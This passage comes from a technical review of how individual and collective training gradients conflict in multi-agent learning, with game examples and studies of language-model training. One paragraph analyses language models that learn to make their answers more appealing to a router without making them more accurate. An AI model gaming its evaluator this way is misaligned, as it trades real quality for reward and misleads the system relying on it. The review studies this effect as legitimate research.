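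The agents use the bound to decide how much of one another's losses to take on. They start with only their own losses and incur a penalty for mixing. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a slightly different mixture for a random number of training steps. If its loss goes up, it moves the mixture the other way, and otherwise it leaves the mixture alone. Willis and colleagues (2023) point out that the penalty can keep the group from reaching its best outcome.

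Studies of language-model agents have also used the price of anarchy. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) divides a simulated society's total utility by the highest possible total, so 1 is again ideal, but here lower values are worse. It also classifies each action by whether its effect on the agent's utility, and on the society's, is positive, negative or zero. An action that raises the agent's utility but lowers the society's is analogous to a negative cosine similarity between the individual and collective gradients, although the classification covers single actions rather than policy changes.

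### Training signals that set agents against their team

Crediting each agent with its own reward can create a conflict even when the designer cares only about the team. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, tested this in a game they call the directed dilemma. Twenty agents stand in a circle, and a tempting action benefits the agent that takes it but harms only the next two agents. The tempting action changes over time.

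Agents trained with PPO on advantages computed from their own rewards overused the tempting action and finished with a team return of −159. With the nearest neighbours' rewards also included in the advantage, the return was +158. The results hardly varied over five runs. Only one of the two agents harmed by the action is a nearest neighbour, so counting half the harm was enough. This fits a threshold, since an agent needs to count only enough of the harm to outweigh its private gain.

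In Zhao and Li's three other games, an agent bears at least part of the harm it causes, and adding neighbours' rewards barely changed the return or slightly lowered it. They also trained controllers for 196 traffic signals in a simulated road grid. The return was 1,653 when each signal's advantage was based only on its own reward, and 1,664 when it included the rewards of signals up to two junctions away. Including all 196 rewards reduced the return to 1,068 and more than doubled the average queue length. The full team's reward gives the right gradient on average, but the rewards of distant junctions add noise to it. Removing the conflict may therefore take far less sharing than it takes for noise to become the main problem.

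The same choice can arise in teams of language models. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which several models answer a question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Every model learns from the result under shared reward, but only the model that the router picked does under winner-take-all credit.

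They prove that winner-take-all credit trains each model to maximise its own expected reward from being picked. Each model's update differs from the gradient of the system's reward by exactly the gradient of the reward the model takes from its competitors. In this report's notation, winner-take-all follows g_ind, the system's gradient is g_ind + e, and the difference is −e. If two models both answer correctly and the router picks the first with probability 0.8, winner-take-all gives the first model an average reward of 0.8, although the system would have done equally well without that model.

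A model has a conflict when the same change raises its own expected reward and lowers the system's. Suppose one model is right half the time and its competitor 80% of the time, and the first learns to make its answers more attractive to the router without making them more accurate. For each unit increase in its probability of being picked, its own expected reward rises by 0.5 and the system's falls by 0.3. If the accuracies were reversed, both rewards would rise, so only the less accurate model has a conflict. To stop harming the system, that model would need a weight of about 0.77 on the average of the two models' rewards.

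There is little evidence yet that this matters in practice. In eight small systems with exact gradients, winner-take-all always ended below shared reward. With three-billion-parameter language models on school mathematics problems, Ben-Gal and Tong could not statistically distinguish winner-take-all's bias from zero. Their larger training test used nine models and a router that picked among them at random, which removes the bias because no answer can improve a model's chance of being picked.

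With the bias gone, winner-take-all had an advantage because its updates were less noisy. At one learning rate, it raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong's alternative takes the shared reward and subtracts an estimate of what the system would have earned without the model. This reduces the noise without changing the system's expected gradient. The alternative beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons at the three learning rates chosen for the main test.

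## Does a negative cosine predict that cooperation will fail?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to track the cosine between individual and collective gradients through training in a social dilemma and compare it with the group's performance. Kim and Sycara come closest. Their algorithm computes the inner product of the two gradients at every update in Unfair Coins, Cleanup and Harvest, but they report only returns and measures of equality, not the cosine or a conflict rate. Li and colleagues computed an individual and a collective PPO loss in Cleanup and Harvest, so they could also have recorded the cosine. Tessera and colleagues did record cosines, but between different agents' gradients over a shared network, which measures interference.

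A useful test needs runs that differ in outcome. Selfish training in Cleanup fails so regularly that there is no variation in outcome to predict. The Harvest runs by Willis and colleagues are a better test, because selfish agents kept the apples growing in groups of up to four but not in larger ones. If conflict predicts failure, it should be clearly more frequent with five agents than with four, and the difference should appear before the apples run out.

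In Kim and Sycara's theory, training can succeed despite negative cosines. Their proof that all agents end up with equal returns assumes that conflicts keep recurring, so a run that goes as they intend would produce negative cosines repeatedly. The outcome also depends on which gradient the agents follow. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the cosine is −1 everywhere, but learners cooperate if they follow the collective gradient and defect if they follow their individual gradients. So the sign could at most predict whether agents that follow their individual gradients will cooperate, and in small games this can be checked by calculation.

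### Two games in which agreement ends badly

In a Stag Hunt, each of two players chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. Suppose each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, a player that switches from hare to stag changes its own expected payoff by 4q − 3. The switch also adds 4q to the partner's expected payoff, so their combined expected payoff changes by 8q − 3.

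The gradients therefore conflict only when q is between 3/8 and 3/4. Both point towards stag above that range and towards hare below it. Below 3/8 the cosine is +1, even though two hare catchers get a total of 6 and two stag hunters get 8. The Stag Hunt discussed earlier had no range of q where both gradients pointed towards the safe choice, because that choice gave each player only 1 when both made it.

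Suppose that both players start with a 0.6 probability of hunting stag and take steps proportional to their own gradients, with the same small, constant learning rate. While the probability falls to 3/8, the gradients conflict and the expected total drops from 5.28 to about 4.88. This takes 57% of the time the players need to give up stag altogether. From then on the cosine is +1, and the total climbs to 6 as failed hunts become rarer. A researcher who looked only at the later part of the run would see full agreement and a rising return while the players settled on the worse of two equilibria. Players that both start at 0.3 also end up hunting hare, but without any conflict, and following the collective gradient from there would lead to the same result.

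The second game is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Let the price be 1 minus total output and let production cost nothing. The payoffs are the same as in the Tragedy of the Commons described earlier, with output in place of the amount taken. "The group" here means the two firms, not their customers. When both firms produce x, the slope of a firm's own profit is 1 − 3x and the slope of the total profit is 1 − 4x.

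The gradients conflict only when each firm's output is between 1/4 and 1/3. Below 1/4, a firm that produces more raises both its own profit and the total. Selfish learners that start there pass the best joint output at 1/4, then slow down as they approach 1/3, where a firm's own slope is zero and the cosine is undefined. Total profit at 1/3 is 11% below its maximum, and its slope is still −1/3, so the pair would gain if either firm cut back. The cosine is also undefined at 1/4 because the collective slope is zero there, although each firm's own slope is 1/4.

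Another reason to record the gradients' lengths is that they distinguish these two cases. With sampled play, the estimated individual gradient at the selfish equilibrium would be only noise. If the two gradients were estimated from separate batches, about half the cosines would be negative, which would look as if the objectives were unrelated.

| Game and starting point | Cosine at the start | When the gradients conflict | Where selfish learners end | Share of the best total |
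|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, both at 0.3 | +1 | Never | Hare | 75% |
| Stag Hunt, both at 0.6 | −1 | Until the probability falls to 3/8 | Hare | 75% |
| Stag Hunt, both at 0.8 | +1 | Never | Stag | 100% |
| Cournot, both at 0.1 | +1 | Once output passes 1/4 | Output of 1/3 | 89% |
| Cournot, both at 0.3 | −1 | Throughout | Output of 1/3 | 89% |
| Cournot, both at 0.45 | +1 | Never | Output of 1/3 | 89% |

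In these games, both negative starting cosines precede a poor outcome, but so do three of the four positive ones. A positive starting cosine is therefore weak evidence of a good outcome.

### When conflict harms a multi-task learner

Researchers have studied when conflict between two gradients makes training worse in multi-task learning. As noted earlier, Yu and colleagues expect harm when conflict coincides with very unequal gradient lengths and high curvature. They measure how similar the lengths are by Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as one gradient becomes much longer than the other. High curvature means the slope of the total loss changes quickly along the step.

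The longer gradient dominates the sum, so the step mainly serves one task. High curvature then makes the first-order approximation overestimate the improvement on that task and underestimate the damage to the other. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with two losses shaped like deep, curved valleys. The Adam optimiser reaches the floor of one valley and stalls at a point where all three conditions hold.

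The theorem described earlier, which compares one PCGrad step with one plain step along the sum, puts exact bounds on all three. Let L be the largest possible curvature, ℓ a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, and t the step size. Define

ξ = (1 − cos²) ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

The theorem requires cos ≤ −Φ, ℓ ≥ ξL and t ≥ 2/(ℓ − ξL).

These conditions are hard to meet. The cleaning-and-picking gradients conflict too mildly for the first condition and also fail the second, because ξ is about 1.8 and ℓ cannot exceed L. If the individual gradient were ten times as long as the collective one, with the same cosine of −0.6, Φ would fall to 0.2 and ξ to 0.81. The theorem would then apply only if the curvature along the step were more than 81% of the maximum and the step size were at least 10.7/L.

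The theorem's minimum step size is always longer than 2/ℓ. When the curvature is constant along the step, a plain gradient step that long overshoots and raises the total loss, so the theorem shows only that PCGrad does no worse than a harmful step. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help when they don't hold, but the theorem doesn't justify treating a negative cosine by itself as a sign of trouble.

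Yu and colleagues' conditions matter more for agents that follow a weighted sum of the individual and collective gradients than for selfish agents. A selfish agent follows only its individual gradient, so its next small step harms the group whenever the cosine is negative.

### Evidence from language models

Several studies from 2026, most of them on language models, compare a single model's gradients with how much learning one thing harms its performance on another. None involves a mixed-motive game.

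In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a close link between the inner product of gradients and forgetting. They split benchmark questions into those a model answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained it on the second group. For each question in the first group, they computed the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the second group. Among the questions with a negative inner product, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third.

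On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 48.9% of the questions in the third with the most negative inner products and 1.4% in the third with the least negative. The most negative third had the higher rate of forgetting in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, though in one the rates were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%. Every question in both groups had a negative inner product, so the sign alone would have predicted forgetting for all of them. The rate of forgetting instead varied with how negative the inner product was, and the inner product, unlike the cosine, depends on the gradients' lengths.

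In the same study, Yang and colleagues also froze the parameters whose own contribution to the inner product was negative, usually between half and three quarters of the total, and trained the rest. On MMLU, the Qwen model learned 168 new questions either way, but it forgot 188 old ones under ordinary training and none with freezing. This result supports the claim that opposing gradient components cause the forgetting more strongly than a correlation would. However, the method requires access to everything the model should remember.

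Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *SPICE* (2026), which selects training data for language models, measures how far each example's gradient points against the average gradient. Examples with greater conflict added less to the paper's measure of usefulness, with a rank correlation of −0.79. *GRAIN* (2026) compares a failed training run with a successful one. In the failed run, 43.2% of iterations had both a negative cosine between groups of examples and a near-zero total gradient, compared with 12.4% in the successful run. Because the count requires both conditions, it does not show what the cosine alone would have predicted. The rate in the failed run also passed 50% only late in training, so it could be partly a symptom of the failure.

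Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found that training on one subject can seriously damage performance on another even when their gradients barely conflict overall. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. The mathematics score rose to 66.5 after the mathematics stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering and ended at 57.7. The cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients over the whole model stayed near zero, because consistent conflict in some modules largely cancelled consistent agreement in others. However, they measured this cosine in a separate run that trained on all four subjects together, so it may differ from the cosine during the sequential training.

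Ding and colleagues explain the damage partly by curvature. The change in an earlier task's loss has two parts: a first-order term, which is the task's gradient times the later change in parameters, and a curvature term, which grows with the square of that change. Once training on mathematics has converged, its gradient is close to zero, so the curvature term can dominate. They found that curvature was four to seven times as high along a selected part of the later change as along comparable random directions. Undoing a selected part of the change, with a budget of 9.8%, recovered 57.4% of the mathematics accuracy lost during training on question answering.

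The Cournot firms face the same problem when they start at the output that maximizes their total profit. If each firm raises its output from 0.25 to 0.30, total profit falls from 0.25 to 0.24, even though its slope was zero at the starting point. The loss comes entirely from curvature, so no cosine measured at that point could have shown it.

The evidence from whole training runs is mixed. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares the total parameter changes that different tasks produce, rather than gradients at one moment. After reinforcement learning, the cosines between tasks averaged about 0.00001, and training on the tasks in sequence raised accuracy by an average of 24.9% relative to the original model. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, the cosines were on the order of 0.1 to 1, and training in sequence lowered accuracy by 23.1%. But many of those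 larger cosines were positive, and the supervised changes were more than 200 times as large, so their size may explain the drop in accuracy better than the angles between them.

A cosine can also change sign during training. *ORPG* (2026) trains one policy on several rewards over 100 steps. In the version that leaves conflicts unresolved, the average cosine was 0.66 over the first 33 steps, and conflicts appeared only later. Individual updates could conflict even when the average for their step was positive. In *CORD*, the gradient records and the success curves that motivate the method come from different models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and the other with 3 billion, so comparing them does not link the conflict rate to success within a run.

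Whether two totals conflict also depends on how each weights its parts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies why training a model to succeed at least once in several attempts can make its single attempts worse. The two objectives conflict only when the first gives extra weight to questions whose improvement harms the rest, so the presence of such questions is not enough. Similarly, harm to a few agents in a game does not by itself create a conflict with the group.

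### How far can a local measurement see?

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far accurate local measurements can predict a whole training run. They nudged a language model's parameters in chosen directions and measured the effect on its confidence in facts it already knew. A first-order model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, across language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the first-order model still failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times as large as any for which they had validated the first-order model.

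They also prove a limit that better measurement cannot remove. For any neighbourhood of the starting point, two smooth systems can have the same values, noise and derivatives up to a chosen order inside it, yet differ by any amount up to 1 in the probability of an event decided at the second step. The cosine uses only first derivatives at one point, so it can't determine an outcome decided outside the region where those derivatives hold.

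Su and Zhang had more success with the narrower question of how likely the model's confidence in a fact was to fall below a boundary near zero. A bound that ignored changes in the measured responses during training failed in 14 of 112 conditions. A more cautious bound that allowed for these changes held in every condition but gave guarantees for fewer facts. This suggests measuring the cosine repeatedly in games and checking how fast both gradients change. Su and Zhang's measurements also depended on plain gradient descent. Under Adam, which Kim and Sycara use, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

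In games, the other agents also learn, which adds a source of change that these language-model runs lack. Both the individual and the collective gradient treat the other agents' policies as fixed. In the Stag Hunt, if both players hunt stag with probability 0.3, the slope of the total payoff with respect to each player's probability is −0.6. Adding the two effects therefore predicts a loss of 0.36 if both raise the probability to 0.6, but the total rises by 0.36, from 4.92 to 5.28. The 0.72 difference arises because each player's increase makes the other's more valuable, an effect that no gradient over one player's parameters includes.

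A fixed policy can still respond to what an agent does within a game, for example by returning its cooperation, and the individual gradient includes those responses. The gradient leaves out how the other agents' policies will change through learning. Both kinds of response can let selfish learners cooperate.

### Selfish learners that end up cooperating

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Each agent's policy has two parameters. Reciprocity is the probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness is the probability of cooperating after its partner defected. At every learning step, each agent updates its policy along the exact gradient of its own average payoff.

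If a partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by r, each extra unit of cooperation makes the partner cooperate r units more in the long run. The agent therefore gains br − c, which is positive when r is above c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin do not calculate collective gradients, but these are easy to derive from their model. The partner gains b − cr from the same change, so the pair gains (b − c)(1 + r), which is always positive. So with a single partner, the cosine is −1 when r is below c/b and +1 when it is above. The conflict that was unavoidable in the one-shot game disappears here when the partner is reciprocal enough.

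In the main simulations, b was 1, c was 0.5, and the agents started with random strategies. Both entries of every agent's individual gradient were negative at the start, so each agent could gain by becoming less reciprocal and less forgiving. Since the group gains when any agent cooperates more, every agent's cosine was negative. This was true whether all agents had a learning rate of 0.2 or each had its own rate between 0.01 and 0.39, because the learning rate scales an agent's step without changing its gradient.

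The two populations ended at opposite extremes, although they could not have been told apart by their starting cosines. With equal rates, all agents learned to defect unconditionally and earned almost nothing. With varied rates, they approached generous tit-for-tat, which almost always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. This strategy earns about 0.499 per round, compared with 0.4995 for unconditional cooperation.

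Forgiveness collapsed in both populations at first, but slow learners with high reciprocity stayed reciprocal if their learning rates were low enough. Once no agent forgave defections, these reciprocal agents made it profitable for others to reciprocate too. When Wolfe and Plotkin swapped equal and unequal learning rates at this stage, the results stayed the same as long as the new equal rate was low, so the strategies that had survived the collapse determined the outcome. At generous tit-for-tat, r equals c/b and the individual gradient is zero, so the cosine is undefined, as it is at the Cournot equilibrium. Here, though, the outcome is nearly the best possible.

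They also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with varied learning rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations always regained high reciprocity when rates varied and never did when rates were equal. Small random errors in the updates could also lead a population with equal rates to cooperate, although two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection. Cooperation was less predictable in groups of ten and more common when the benefit was large relative to the cost. These results all come from policies with two parameters and exact gradients. Whether varied learning rates would help neural-network agents in Cleanup remains untested.

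In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study cooperation that depends on reputation. In their game, a donor can give up immediate reward to benefit a recipient, who then sends a signal about the donor's behaviour. Later partners use such signals to decide how much to give the donor, so donating can raise the donor's later rewards.

Their learner fits models of the other agents' policies to public observations, then differentiates its own expected reward through those models. It gets no bonus for helping others. In a population with fixed rules for judging donors, it reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, the same as when it had direct access to the other agents' policies. Four standard or reputation-based learning methods failed in every setting that required treating partners differently, because each learned to act the same way regardless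 of a partner's reputation. All the methods faced the same incentives, so a conflict of interest cannot explain why only some failed. An estimated individual gradient that misses the delayed effects of reputation could therefore conflict with the collective gradient even where the true individual gradient does not. Only one agent was learning, so the experiment does not show whether a whole population of such learners would cooperate.

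Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) take the partner's learning into account in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their learning-aware agent maximises its reward over a series of episodes, between which its partner updates its policy, whereas a naive learner tries to increase its reward within one episode. The learning-aware agent's gradient therefore accounts for the reward it will earn later by influencing what its partner learns.

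A naive partner averages its experience over many parallel episodes before it updates, so a single action has only a small effect on what it learns, but the resulting change affects all of the partner's later episodes. To estimate the gradient, COALA-PG adds up these small effects over the parallel episodes and scales down the reward from the current episode to match. Without this correction, immediate reward far outweighs the benefit of influencing the partner.

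Meulemans and colleagues first used exact gradients in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 32 random seeds. Learning-aware agents forced naive learners to cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to do this met, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and they ended up cooperating fairly. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents cooperated even when they started by always defecting, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting because they could no longer watch others learn.

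The pattern held with recurrent neural networks and sampled play. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a simplified two-player version of Cleanup in which players can temporarily freeze each other. After training in a mixed group, COALA-PG agents that played each other earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. These results come from five seeds. The agents were still selfish, but they followed the gradient over many episodes instead of the one-episode gradient in Kim and Sycara's definition. The one-episode gradient could conflict with the group's gradient even when the gradient over many episodes favours cooperation.

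Language models can learn this kind of selective cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions influence its opponent's learning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, over eight seeds, the trained agents earned nearly as much from playing each other as they would have from full cooperation. They also cooperated with an agent that always cooperates and defected against one that always defects. In a negotiation game, they cooperated with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards and avoided exploitation by agents trained only on their own rewards.
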